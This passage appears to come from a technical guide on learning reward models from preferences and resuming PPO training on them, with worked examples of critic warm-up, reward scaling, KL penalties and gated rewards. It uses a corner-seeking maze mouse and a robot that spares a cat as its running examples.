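Moving a learned reward to an environment with different rules is also risky. Skalse and colleagues prove that data derived from an agent's estimates of future reward, such as expert demonstrations, leave the reward essentially unconstrained wherever the effects of an action have changed, if the reward can depend on the state an action leads to. Comparisons determine more about the reward, but they don't constrain it for steps that were impossible in the original environment, such as jumping over a wall.

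All these results assume unlimited data and a labeller that follows the assumed noise model. The maze study met neither condition. Bradley-Terry also assumes that preferences never form a cycle. Rajaram and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic for people.

### Building the network

A reward model can only distinguish behaviors that differ in its input. Nait El Barj and Sautory's network scores each move using the states before and after it, so it can distinguish approaching the cheese from moving away. Katkuri and colleagues give their network a single image of 300 by 300 pixels, so it can reward a half-open drawer but can't distinguish whether the robot arm is opening or closing it.

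Designers also have to choose the reward model's starting point. In chatbot training, it usually starts as a copy of the language model it will train. Jelley and colleagues tested a similar idea with their Bleeding Edge agent, which ran to one of three jump pads. One set of reward models used internal features from the agent's own network, and the other used a random projection of each image. The researchers kept the agent's network and the projection fixed and trained a small network on top to predict preferences. The labels came from a program that ranked the chosen pad above the other pads, any pad above none, and faster runs above slower ones.

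Reward models that used the agent's features predicted more than 90% of preferences on 1,400 held-out runs after training on about 100 comparisons. It takes only about 15 runs to produce that many comparisons, because the researchers compared every pair in each set of runs. With all 1,000 training runs, these models reached 100%. Models that used random projections did worse at every training-set size, and their accuracy varied widely.

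The experiment shows that features from a trained agent are better than random ones, but not that they are better than features learned from the preferences themselves. Testing that would have required a third network with all its layers trained on the labels, like the one in the maze study. The agent's features also covered the last 32 frames, about three seconds of play, while each random projection covered only one.

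Building the reward model on the agent's own network could be a disadvantage when the goal is to correct that agent. If the agent learned to run to the corner, its features may represent the corner well and the cheese poorly, and a reward model built on fixed features can't recover what they leave out. This wouldn't necessarily happen, since the mouse that Mini and colleagues studied did track the cheese internally. Training the copied layers on the preferences too would reduce the risk but require more labels.

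Many designers train several reward models and average their outputs. Christiano and colleagues trained each network on a different random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement and as large as the full set, so each saw about 63% of the distinct labels. Averaging reduces errors specific to one network, but not errors they all learned from biased labels. Each network can also end up with its own constant and scale. If one gives rewards between 0 and 1 and another between 0 and 20, the second will dominate a simple average, so the designer should put the rewards on a common scale first.

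Even a single network needs its output kept in a sensible range. Jelley and colleagues penalised large weights, then rescaled the output so that the worst training run scored 0 and the best scored 1. They call this step crucial but often overlooked. However, it makes the scale depend on two extreme runs, so one very bad run can squeeze the others together near 1.

Katkuri and colleagues instead end their network with a function that keeps every reward between −1 and 1. This stops the scale from growing, but it also means two single images can differ by at most 2 points, so the predicted chance of preferring one can't exceed 88%. If the labels are more consistent than that, training pushes good images towards 1 and bad ones towards −1, which leaves less room to distinguish images at either end.

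Finally, the designer should hold out rollouts, rather than pairs, to test the reward model. Each rollout appears in many pairs, so after a random split of the pairs, a network could memorise one score per rollout and predict most of the held-out labels without learning anything about the task. The test should use only pairs in which both rollouts were held out. Holding out 20% of the rollouts leaves only about 4% of all possible pairs for the test. Another 32% pair a training rollout with a held-out one, and the designer can leave these out or report them separately. Two image frames taken a moment apart are nearly identical, so they should also be on the same side of the split.

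### Ranking several rollouts at once

A language model can also rank several rollouts in one query. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best rollout, then the best of those remaining, and so on. If S₍₁₎ is the total of the top-ranked rollout and S₍K₎ that of the last, the probability of the ranking is

$$P=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{S_{(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{S_{(j)}}}$$

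For three rollouts with totals of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of picking the best one first is 0.67, and the probability of then picking the second best is 0.73. The correct ranking therefore has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. With two rollouts, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

The designer can instead split the ranking into three pairs and use the ordinary loss. The product of the pairwise probabilities is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.88, or 0.47. Multiplying them treats the three verdicts as independent, although the third follows from the other two.

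In August 2026, Katkuri and colleagues compared these options on three simulated robot-arm tasks, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the labeller. They trained each agent for 100,000 steps, using SAC rather than PPO, and repeated every setting five times. Each agent got four comparisons or rankings per round for 182 rounds. Wang and colleagues' RL-VLM-F used two queries for each comparison, and the other methods used one. The table shows final success rates, with slashes separating the results for rankings of three, four and five images.

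| Method | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one query each | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Pairs, two queries each (RL-VLM-F) | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Rankings split into pairs | 83 / 84 / 89% | 44 / 52 / 47% | 36 / 45 / 7% |
| Rankings with Plackett-Luce | 74 / 86 / 81% | 40 / 48 / 54% | 22 / 41 / 26% |
| Oracle baseline | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Katkuri and colleagues fairly describe Plackett-Luce as competitive, but the table gives no good reason to prefer it to splitting the rankings. Its clearest advantage was on the button-pressing task with five images, where it scored 26% against 7%. That difference had a p-value of 0.045, which rose to 0.405 after correction for the number of comparisons. On the door and button tasks, many of the averages had standard errors of 10 to 20 percentage points, so the experiment could also have missed a real advantage.

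Ranking five images at a time instead of two did not make the agents better at opening the drawer. A ranking of five contains ten pairwise comparisons, so the reward models trained on these rankings had ten times as many comparisons as those trained on single pairs, but many of the extra comparisons follow from the others. The prompt also required a complete ranking even when the differences were subtle, so some comparisons were probably guesses. Longer rankings also make position bias harder to remove, because five images have 120 possible orders instead of two. A designer would have to shuffle the images for each query rather than try every order.

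The choice of images made a much larger difference. In a smaller test with one ranking of three images per round, agents opened the drawer 27% of the time when the images came from random moments, and 93% of the time when the researchers chose images from different stages of the task. Each method had only three runs, but the agents with varied images did better in all three. A ranking of three nearly identical images gives the reward model little to learn from, whichever formula the designer uses.

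### Agreement with the labeller and success of the agent

The usual score for a reward model is the share of held-out labels it predicts correctly. A high score shows that the model usually gives the preferred rollout a higher total reward. It doesn't show that the labeller was right, or that the model divides the total correctly between steps. Suppose the true rewards for four steps are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the learned rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Both sets sum to 1, but their correlation is −0.33.

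Rajaram and colleagues measured this correlation for the Preference Transformer, an existing reward model with a Bradley-Terry loss. They reversed up to 40% of the labels in a set of human preferences between recordings of simulated robots, fitted the model to the result, and used its rewards to train policies on a fixed set of recordings. The table shows averages of eight runs for a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. With the environment reward, the walker's normalised return was 108 and the hopper's was 92.

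| Labels reversed | Walker: correlation | Walker: return | Hopper: correlation | Hopper: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 110 | 0.04 | 74 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 110 | 0.08 | 86 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 109 | 0.03 | 50 |
| 40% | −0.14 | 94 | −0.04 | 59 |

The walker's return hardly changed while the correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.11, and the hopper did fairly well with step rewards that were almost unrelated to the true ones. So a low correlation doesn't show that a reward is useless. The reward model may have credited the right behaviour at the wrong moment. Training on fixed recordings may also have protected these policies from errors in the reward, since it tends to keep them close to behaviour in the data. PPO doesn't train on fixed recordings, so reward errors may do more harm with it.

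Rajaram and colleagues propose a different reward, which scores behaviour by its similarity to the preferred recordings as a group. It correlated better with the environment reward than the Preference Transformer did in every setting, and agents trained on it had returns 5.5 points higher on average. But a higher correlation didn't always come with a higher return. On another set of hopper recordings with no labels reversed, the new reward had a correlation of 0.55 and a return of 80, while the Preference Transformer had a correlation of −0.09 and a return of 90. Those returns varied too much between runs to show which reward was better.

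An accurate reward model can also fail to train the agent if the agent rarely earns the reward. In Bleeding Edge, more accurate reward models generally trained better agents. But reward models built on the agent's own features were as accurate for the right-hand pad as for the left, and the agent still struggled to learn to go right because it had too few successes.

Jelley and colleagues solved this without changing the reward model. They took the highest-scoring 20% of training runs, trained the agent to imitate them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. The agent learned to reach the right-hand pad reliably in the same amount of training.

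Before training the agent, a designer can look for some of these problems by plotting the reward at each step of a few rollouts. For the corner-seeking mouse, the plot should show whether the reward falls when the mouse turns away from the cheese or only after it reaches the empty corner.

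## Resuming PPO on the learned reward

Using the reward model takes little new code. The training program gets each reward from the reward model instead of the game, or combines the two, and PPO continues from where it stopped. But long training on the old reward has shaped the agent's critic, running statistics and behavior, and all of these can hinder training on the new reward.

### One round of PPO

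PPO works in rounds, as Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) describe in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In each round, the current policy runs for a fixed number of steps, usually in many copies of the environment at once. Nait El Barj and Sautory list 256 steps in each of 128 mazes. The program records each state, the action taken, and the probability the policy gave that action. It then runs the reward model on these steps and stores the outputs as rewards.

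Next, the program works out whether each action did better than expected. The critic, V, predicts the discounted reward still to come from a state. Its error at step *t* is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

An action can pay off later, so its advantage also includes later errors, with less and less weight:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\kappa\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\kappa)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

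Most papers write κ as λ, which here already stands for the mixing weight. The maze study set κ to 0.95.

Finally, PPO makes several passes over the recorded steps, raising the probability of actions with positive advantages and lowering that of actions with negative ones. For each step it maximises

$$L=\min\big(\rho\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big),\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

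Here ρ is the action's new probability divided by its probability when the round began, and ε is usually about 0.2. The program then discards the data and starts the next round.

Suppose the mouse is at a fork where the policy turns towards the cheese 20% of the time and towards an empty corner 80%. In this round, it turns towards the cheese. The reward model gives the step 0.5, and the critic predicts a return of 2.0 before the turn and 2.1 after it. If γ is 0.999 and we ignore later steps, the advantage is 0.5 + 2.098 − 2.0, or about 0.6.

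At first ρ is 1, so L is 0.6. If the probability is a logistic function of a single parameter and the learning rate is 0.1, five gradient steps raise the probability to 20.8%, 21.6%, 22.5%, 23.4% and 24.4%. The fifth gradient step takes ρ to 1.22. The clipped term is now fixed at 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 and is the smaller of the two, so raising the probability further doesn't increase L. The gradient is therefore zero, and this rollout step has no more effect on the policy in this round.

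The minimum matters when an update has moved a probability the wrong way. Suppose the advantage was −0.6, but updates for other states had raised the probability of the turn to 30%. The minimum would make L −0.9 rather than the clipped value of −0.72, so the gradient would still push the probability down.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on the updates. The full objective also includes a squared-error term that trains the critic and an entropy bonus that rewards the policy for staying random.

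### A critic that predicts the old reward

When the reward changes, the critic's predictions become wrong. Suppose the mouse is one step from the cheese, where the critic has learned from the environment reward to predict 10. The new reward model gives 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for every other step. If the mouse eats the cheese, the episode ends and the error is 1 − 10 = −9. If it waits, the error is 0 + 0.999 × 10 − 10 = −0.01. The first updates therefore teach the mouse not to eat the cheese, even though the reward model rewards only eating it.

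The mistake also spreads to earlier actions. With the maze study's settings, an action ten steps before the cheese receives about 59% of the −9. If κ were 1, the critic's later predictions would cancel out, and the program would compare both eating and waiting against the same wrong prediction, which would add noise but wouldn't favour waiting.

The critic eventually learns the new reward, but the policy may have lost its skills by then. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe such a collapse in *ADEPT*. They used PPO to train a simulated robot arm and hand to pick up objects and move them to a target position, then switched to a new task, inserting a peg into a hole, with its own reward. When they simply continued training, the robot's success at the part of the task it could already do fell to 0% within a few updates.

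To fix this, they first trained a new policy network to imitate the old one, because the new task came with different sensor inputs. They then froze the policy and trained a fresh critic on the new reward for 20 rounds. After that, they trained both with a much lower learning rate for the policy and a tighter clip. The table shows the results of changing one part of this procedure at a time, with five runs for each variant.

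| Variant | Runs that reached the final difficulty | Success during training |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 5 of 5 | 46.0% |
| No critic warm-up | 4 of 5 | 28.4% |
| No imitation step | 4 of 5 | 38.5% |
| Clip at 0.2 instead of 0.05 | 5 of 5 | 46.8% |
| Policy learning rate 100 times higher | 0 of 5 | 0% |

Warming up the critic helped a lot, but the agent didn't learn at all without the low learning rate. The tighter clip made almost no difference. This is the most relevant evidence for a designer who changes the reward under PPO, though the new reward was hand-written and the inputs changed too. The table also doesn't show whether a critic with the wrong predictions does more harm than an untrained one.

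### Warming up the critic

Other studies also show that a bad critic can ruin a good policy. In *PIRLNav* (2023), an agent that had learned to find objects by imitation rapidly got worse when its training resumed with a randomly initialized critic. Training the critic first on rollouts from the frozen policy, then gradually raising the policy's learning rate from zero over 4 million steps, fixed the problem. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that these rollouts should come from the same policy because the critic has to predict that policy's returns, which may differ from those in recordings of another policy.

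*EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the link directly with language models that played small puzzle games. Adding more noise to a well-trained critic's output made the policy steadily worse. Training only the critic for the first 200 steps made the policy's learning faster and steadier. Initially comparing each return with its batch average, instead of the critic's estimate, had a similar effect.

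They also offer a simple test of whether the critic is ready. If G is the return the agent actually got, the explained variance is

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G-V)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}$$

A perfect critic scores 1. At zero or below, the critic adds at least as much noise as it removes, so a constant prediction would do at least as well. A designer can calculate the score before the first update from a batch of rollouts scored with the new reward. The score doesn't reflect an error that is the same in every state, so it's worth also comparing the average prediction with the average return.

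The warm-up can be short. In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026), a new critic learned quickly in a warm-up lasting 0.5% of training, which would be 125,000 of the maze study's last 25 million steps. The 2026 paper used a different kind of algorithm from PPO, however. Its agents also generally did better when the new critic could influence the policy during the warm-up, so freezing the policy may not always be best.

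A warm-up can also destabilise training. *Policy Decorator* (2024) reports this for SAC, an algorithm that adjusts its entropy bonus during training. When the bonus was held fixed during the warm-up and then released, training diverged in three of six runs. PPO normally keeps this bonus fixed throughout, so it doesn't have the same weakness.

In the maze study, the policy and critic share their convolutional layers, so a warm-up that changes those layers to improve the critic also changes the policy, even if the policy's own last layer is frozen. To avoid this, the designer can train only the critic's last layer or give the critic a separate network.

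Nait El Barj and Sautory don't mention a warm-up or a new critic. Their agents' perfect training scores were measured over only the last 1.5 million steps, so the agents could have lost much of their skill at the switch to the learned reward and recovered it later.

### Old statistics

Many PPO implementations also divide each reward by a running estimate of how much returns vary. This keeps the critic's targets at a manageable size, but the estimate can be slow to adjust to a new reward function.

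Suppose the standard deviation of returns was 3 for the first 50 million steps and is 60 under the learned reward. If the program weights all past steps equally, the variance after 1 million new steps is about (50 × 9 + 1 × 3,600)/51 = 79, ignoring any change in the average. The program divides rewards by its square root, 8.9, when it should divide by 60. Even after 25 million new steps, it divides by only 35. The critic's targets are too large throughout, and its squared errors are inflated even more. If the new rewards are much smaller than the old ones, the program instead shrinks them almost to zero.

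Restarting the estimate at the switch avoids both problems. The designer can compute the new estimate from the same rollouts used to warm up the critic, but should do so before the warm-up, because changing the divisor later changes the critic's targets. The maze study lists reward normalisation among its settings but doesn't mention restarting it. The case for a restart is based more on this arithmetic than on experiments.

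### A policy that no longer explores

PPO can raise the probability of an action only after the agent has tried it. If the mouse turns towards the corner 99.9% of the time, it tries the other direction about once in 1,000 visits to the fork. If the better route needs three such turns in a row, the mouse takes it about once in a billion attempts. The learned reward may be much higher for that route, but the mouse will almost certainly never receive it. Jelley and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when their agent struggled to learn to go right because it rarely went that way.

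The entropy bonus is meant to prevent this, but it may be too weak. At a fork with two actions whose values differ by *D*, a policy trained with a bonus of size *c* settles at odds of e^(*D*/*c*) to 1 in favour of the better one. In the maze study, *c* was 0.01. Taking ten extra steps to the cheese loses about 0.1 points, so ignoring reward normalisation, the mouse would settle at odds of about 22,000 to 1 against the detour. With *c* at 0.05, the odds would be about 7 to 1, and the mouse would take the detour 12% of the time. The designer could therefore raise the bonus when switching to the learned reward and lower it again once the policy has adapted, though the policy would make some mistakes in the meantime.

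Some evidence suggests that this helps. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier work in which a stronger entropy bonus improved adaptation to changing tasks. They also argue that a policy with little randomness is harder to train. They studied agents whose actions are continuous numbers, such as joint movements, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. As σ shrinks, the typical gradient size grows at least as fast as 1/σ, under some conditions, and the steepest curvature of the objective grows as 1/σ². By their rule of thumb, an agent whose σ has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1 needs steps 25 times smaller to stay stable. The mouse chooses from a fixed set of moves, so these results don't apply to it directly.

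An agent that ignores the new reward may also have lost plasticity, meaning that its network no longer learns well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) warns that this is easy to confuse with poor exploration, because an agent's behaviour determines its training data. To tell the two apart, a designer could train a copy of the old network and a newly initialised one to predict returns under the learned reward, using the same varied rollouts. If both learn equally well, poor exploration is the more likely cause.

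### Clipping compared with a KL penalty

The clip limits how far each round moves the policy, but the next round starts from wherever the last one ended. If an action's probability grows 20% per round, it rises from 1% to about 6% after ten rounds, 38% after 20 and 95% after 25. The maze study's last 25 million steps were about 760 rounds, so PPO can completely replace the starting policy. Schulman and colleagues also tested a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty applied to the change from the previous round, so it didn't hold the policy near its starting point either.

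In chatbot training, designers usually add a different KL penalty, measured from the policy at the start of fine-tuning. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}})$$

The starting chatbot already writes fluent, relevant text. The penalty helps preserve that and keeps the chatbot's answers similar to those the reward model learned from.

The penalty helps preserve the mouse's navigation skills, but it also makes the mouse's wrong goal of running to the corner harder to correct. At a single fork, the best policy under the penalty multiplies each action's starting probability by e^(value/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the mouse starts with a 1% chance of turning towards the cheese, and the learned reward makes that turn worth 1 point more than the turn to the corner. The best policy then turns towards the cheese only 2.7%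 of the time with β at 1, but 99.6% of the time with β at 0.1.

The mouse incurs no penalty in a corridor where both goals require the same move. The entire penalty falls on the forks where the goals differ and the mouse has to change its behavior. A weak penalty could therefore preserve navigation and still let the goal change, but only if the learned reward at those forks is large enough to outweigh it. In this example, the turn to the cheese has to be worth at least 4.6β more than the alternative to become the more likely choice.

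The evidence from agents gives little reason to add a penalty by default. Jelley and colleagues tried one and found it unnecessary, probably because they trained only the last layer of the agent's network. When Lee, Yin and colleagues added a penalty with β at 1, success was 0% in all five runs, even at the low learning rate that worked without the penalty. This doesn't rule out a weaker penalty, but a low learning rate and a warmed-up critic can stop the policy collapsing at the switch without tying the agent to its old goal.

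### How a constant changes the best behaviour

PPO can also work perfectly and train the wrong behaviour because of a constant in the learned reward, which comparisons between segments of equal length can't determine. Adding a constant *c* to every step of an episode with *n* steps changes its return by

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

The agent collects more of it in longer episodes. The table shows returns for a mouse that gets 10 points for reaching the cheese, with γ at 0.999 and a limit of 500 steps. The last row is for a version of the maze with lava that ends the episode.

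| Behaviour | No constant | +0.05 per step | −0.05 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the cheese on step 10 | 9.9 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Reaches the cheese on step 300 | 7.4 | 20.4 | −5.6 |
| Wanders for 500 steps | 0 | 19.7 | −19.7 |
| Walks into lava on step 2 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

With an extra 0.05 per step, 500 steps of wandering are worth almost twice as much as going straight to the cheese. A much smaller constant is enough to make the mouse delay. Near the start of an episode, waiting one more step reduces the discounted value of the cheese by about 0.01 points. If each step adds more than that, the mouse does best to put off eating for as long as it can. The delay wouldn't show in the game's score if the mouse still ate the cheese before time ran out.

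With a constant of −0.05, the mouse should hurry. This is harmless, and may even help, if reaching the cheese is the only way to end an episode early. But if there is lava, a mouse that is 185 or more steps from the cheese does better by walking into the lava at once. An unskilled mouse might do so even when the cheese is close, because it is unlikely to get there. The hand-written failure penalty in Shen and colleagues' lava task probably had the same effect.

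In this example, if the cheese is never more than 300 steps away, a constant between about −0.029 and +0.01 makes going straight to the cheese the best behaviour. Dividing rewards by their spread doesn't remove the constant, so the designer has to set it deliberately. To do this, the designer can run the reward model on a few rollouts with known outcomes, including a long aimless one and an early failure, and shift the reward until a quick success has the highest discounted total. Making all episodes the same length also works, because the constant then adds the same amount to every episode.

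### When to switch

If PPO switches to the learned reward early, the policy is still fairly random, so it will try the actions the new reward favours. But an agent that rarely reaches the cheese provides few successes to compare, and it is hard to infer its goal from its mistakes, because a mouse that still runs into walls hasn't yet learned to prefer the corner. Later rollouts show the wrong goal more clearly, but by then the agent explores less and its network may be harder to retrain.

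Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how earlier training affects later learning under PPO. Their agents collected blue jewels and avoided red ones in 100 small mazes at a time. When Juliani and Ash replaced the mazes with 100 new ones of the same kind, agents that kept their old networks ended up worse on the new mazes than agents that started again from random weights. Scrambling the pixels had the same effect. When new mazes were added to the old ones, earlier training gave some benefit, but the agents did worse on unseen mazes.

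Resetting only the network's last layer didn't help in any of these conditions. Methods that kept the weights small or close to their initial values helped, including one that occasionally shrinks all the weights and adds a little noise. The reward rule never changed in these experiments, and the damage built up over up to ten rounds of changes, so a single switch of reward may do less harm. In *Reward Inflation* (2026), for instance, a simulated cheetah trained with SAC to run forwards for a million steps and then had to run backwards. Agents trained with a method meant to keep their neurons active recovered faster, but the others caught up later.

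Nait El Barj and Sautory suggest that their method worked best with a cheese region of size 4 because the agent's learning was still flexible at that size. But they paused every agent after the same number of steps, so they compared maze layouts and didn't test the effect of switching to the learned reward earlier or later.

The designer can save copies of the agent during training, collect rollouts from a late copy, fit the reward model to those, and resume PPO from an earlier copy that still explores. Jelley and colleagues did something similar. They fitted reward models to their fine-tuned agent's rollouts, then used those reward models to train the more varied agent from before fine-tuning. But an earlier copy makes mistakes that the late rollouts don't contain, so the designer should add some of the earlier copy's rollouts to the comparisons.

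## Weighing the learned reward against the environment reward

A designer who keeps the environment reward when PPO resumes has to choose a formula for combining it with the learned reward. The formula determines which reward dominates when the two disagree, so it can matter as much as label quality.

### Formulas for combining two rewards

In the table, R is the environment reward, r̂ is the learned reward, and λ and *c* are weights that the designer chooses.

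| Method | Reward at each step | What the designer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | r̂ | The labels cover everything that matters, including the task itself |
| Weighted mixture | λr̂ + (1 − λ)R | Both rewards are informative and share a scale |
| Added bonus | R + *c*r̂ | The same as for a mixture |
| Gate | R if the reward model approves of the episode, otherwise 0 | No success at the task makes up for a bad verdict |
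| Potential-based shaping | R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | The environment reward is right, and the agent only needs guidance |
| Learned correction | R + r′, where the sum has to predict the labels | The environment reward is a useful first guess |

The mixture and the bonus are equivalent, because dividing R + *c*r̂ by 1 + *c* gives a mixture with λ = *c*/(1 + *c*), and dividing every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. Replacing the environment reward is a bigger change because that reward no longer limits what the agent learns, though the designer can still use it to evaluate the agent. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) separates replacement from methods that add to the task reward.

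### Putting both rewards on one scale

A mixing weight of 0.5 looks like an even split, but it means nothing until the two rewards share a scale. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that is 95% sure one rollout is better gives that rollout a total that is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 points, higher. Reaching the cheese is worth 10 points of environment reward. If the two rewards disagree about a pair of rollouts, a weight of 0.5 turns these differences into about 1.5 and 5 points, so the environment reward prevails by more than three to one. If Δ is the difference in each total, the weight that gives them equal influence is

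$$\lambda=\frac{\Delta_R}{\Delta_R+\Delta_{\hat r}}=\frac{10}{10+2.94}\approx 0.77$$

The weight that gives the two rewards equal influence depends on how long the designer trains the reward model. If the labels are consistent, further training makes the model's predictions more confident and increases the difference between the rewards it gives the preferred and rejected rollouts. Once the model assigns 99.9% probability to the preferred rollout, that difference is 6.9 points and the weight drops to 0.59, even though the labels are the same.

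The balance also depends on which behaviours the agent is choosing between. The three-to-one ratio applies to a choice between reaching the cheese and missing it. If both routes reach the cheese and one takes ten steps longer, the environment returns differ by only about 0.1 points, so a learned difference of 2.9 outweighs the environment reward by about 29 to one at the same λ of 0.5. In the maze study, the detours with small cheese regions also ended at the cheese, so the 10 points for reaching it can't fully explain why the mixture gave no gain there.

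PPO's usual reward normalisation doesn't change the balance between the learned reward and the environment reward, because it divides their sum by a single number. The designer has to rescale the two separately, and the obvious ways of doing this can go wrong. Suppose the designer divides each reward by its standard deviation over single steps. An environment reward of 10 that arrives once every 50 steps has a standard deviation of 1.4, so dividing by it turns the 10 into about 7. After the same scaling, a learned reward that is one standard deviation above average on all 50 steps adds up to 50.

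Dividing by the standard deviation of whole returns avoids that problem but fails when every rollout succeeds. If the mouse always reaches the cheese in 10 to 60 steps, its returns range only from about 9.4 to 9.9, and dividing by their standard deviation would make the cheese worth roughly 70 points. A safer method is to choose two rollouts that differ in the way the designer cares about, such as a success and a failure, and set the weight by comparing the difference in their learned returns with the difference in their environment returns.

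### When each reward arrives

A reward spread over every step can influence PPO more than a larger one given only at the end. Suppose a route takes 50 steps, the cheese gives 10 points on the last step, and the learned reward totals 2.9 points, spread evenly over the route. If the critic still predicts zero everywhere, the first step's advantage is a weighted sum of the rewards, with less weight on later ones. With the maze study's settings, the cheese contributes about 0.8 points to that advantage and the learned reward about 1.1.

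This changes as the critic learns. Once it predicts the cheese accurately, a step that makes success more likely immediately raises the prediction, and the 10 points count almost in full. A resumed agent starts with a critic that already predicts the environment reward but was not trained on the learned one. The cheese then causes little prediction error on the agent's usual route, while every learned reward is unpredicted. The learned reward can therefore dominate the first updates and lose influence later, even if the mixing weight stays the same.

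Chatbot training mostly avoids this complication. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reward typically comes once, at the end of an answer. If a reward model's score and a check for correctness arrive together, the designer only has to balance their sizes.

### Weighted sums in practice

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) added a learned bonus to the reward of a simulated off-road robot. People made 350 comparisons, each between two drives with the same start, goal and obstacles, and gave reasons for their choices, such as "smoothness". The researchers normalised both rewards at each step and gave the learned one a weight of 0.2. The share of drives that reached the goal without a collision rose from 67.5% to 77.5%.

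The result suggests that a small bonus can help without distracting the agent from its task. But with about 30 drives per method, the gain is roughly three more successes. Also, the environment reward already penalized jerky control and driving close to obstacles, so the bonus may partly have strengthened those penalties, which a designer could do without labels.

For language models, *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) combined a reward model trained on human preferences with two separate checks of each answer. One check was for factual errors. The other used a Python program, written by a language model, to test whether the answer followed instructions such as a length limit. The final score was the sum of the reward model's score and the check results, each with a weight of 1.

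Across three benchmarks, the reward model alone picked the better of two answers 56.5% of the time. Adding the checks, which mostly relied on GPT-4o mini, raised this to 72.5%. GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 45.9% when it judged the answers directly. Removing the instruction check lowered accuracy on the instruction-following benchmark from 75.5% to 60.4%, so a check that a program can run added information that was missing from the preferences.

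Here too, the checks and the reward model can have unequal influence despite equal weights. Each check gives a score between 0 and 1, so if one answer passes a check and the other fails it, the check outweighs the reward model whenever the reward model's scores for the two answers differ by less than 1. The researchers used the combined score only on single answers, to choose among 32 of them and to select training examples. They did not train an agent that takes many steps before it succeeds or fails.

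### A verdict that gates the task reward

In a weighted sum, enough success at the task can always make up for bad behaviour. A gate prevents this. Whittingham used a gate in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback on Alignment with Human Values* to teach a simulated robot something its environment reward left out.

The robot moves around a house on a small grid and has to find a piece of fruit. It gets up to 1 point for finding the fruit, and less the longer it takes. A cat stands roughly between the robot and the fruit, and dies if the robot drives over it. The environment reward has no penalty for this. After 13 million steps of PPO, the robot found the fruit in 99.0% of episodes and the cat survived in 37.6%.

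Whittingham then showed GPT-4o mini the images from 10,000 episodes and asked whether the robot's actions aligned with human values. The prompt didn't mention the cat. GPT-4o mini answered yes for 3.0% of the episodes in which the cat died, often because it misidentified the bloodstain as a spill, and no for 0.3% of those in which the cat survived. Each label rated a single episode rather than giving a preference between two. The labels cost $20, and a reward model trained on them correctly predicted 97.6% of the labels on held-out episodes.

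During further training, the robot got its usual reward for finding the fruit only if the reward model rated the whole episode favorably. If the rating was unfavorable, the robot got nothing. If time ran out but the rating was favorable, the robot got a small reward, which Whittingham raised from 0.01 to 0.1 in the second round. With a favorable rating, finding the fruit always earned a larger reward than waiting for time to run out.

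| | Environment reward only | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat survives | 37.6% | 93.6% | 96.9% |
| Robot finds the fruit | 99.0% | 89.9% | 94.1% |
| Average steps | 11.5 | 20.7 | 17.2 |

The improvement is far too large to come from extra training on the old reward, which gave the robot no reason to spare the cat. The episodes became longer because the robot had to go around the cat and sometimes hesitated to approach it.

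The gate matters most when the robot can reach the fruit only by running over the cat. Suppose the fruit is worth 0.9. If the designer instead subtracted 0.5 for the cat's death, the robot would still earn 0.4, so it would drive on. With the gate, it earns nothing if it kills the cat, so it does better to wait for the 0.1.

A gate also makes the reward model's mistakes matter more. If the model wrongly approves of 3% of cat deaths at random, driving over the cat earns only about 3% of the usual reward on average, so the robot has little to gain. But if the mistakes depend on something the robot can control, such as where the stain appears, it can learn to kill the cat there and collect the full reward. False disapproval can remove the entire reward from a good episode. GPT-4o mini's judgments depended heavily on the prompt. When Whittingham asked whether the actions "violate" human values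 instead of whether they "align" with them, nearly all the feedback was negative.

### Learning a correction to a known reward

The designer can also let the labels determine the size of the learned part. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, start from a reward that is available before training, called the prior, and train a network to correct it:

$$\hat r(s,a)=r_0(s,a)+r'\big(s,a,r_0(s,a)\big)$$

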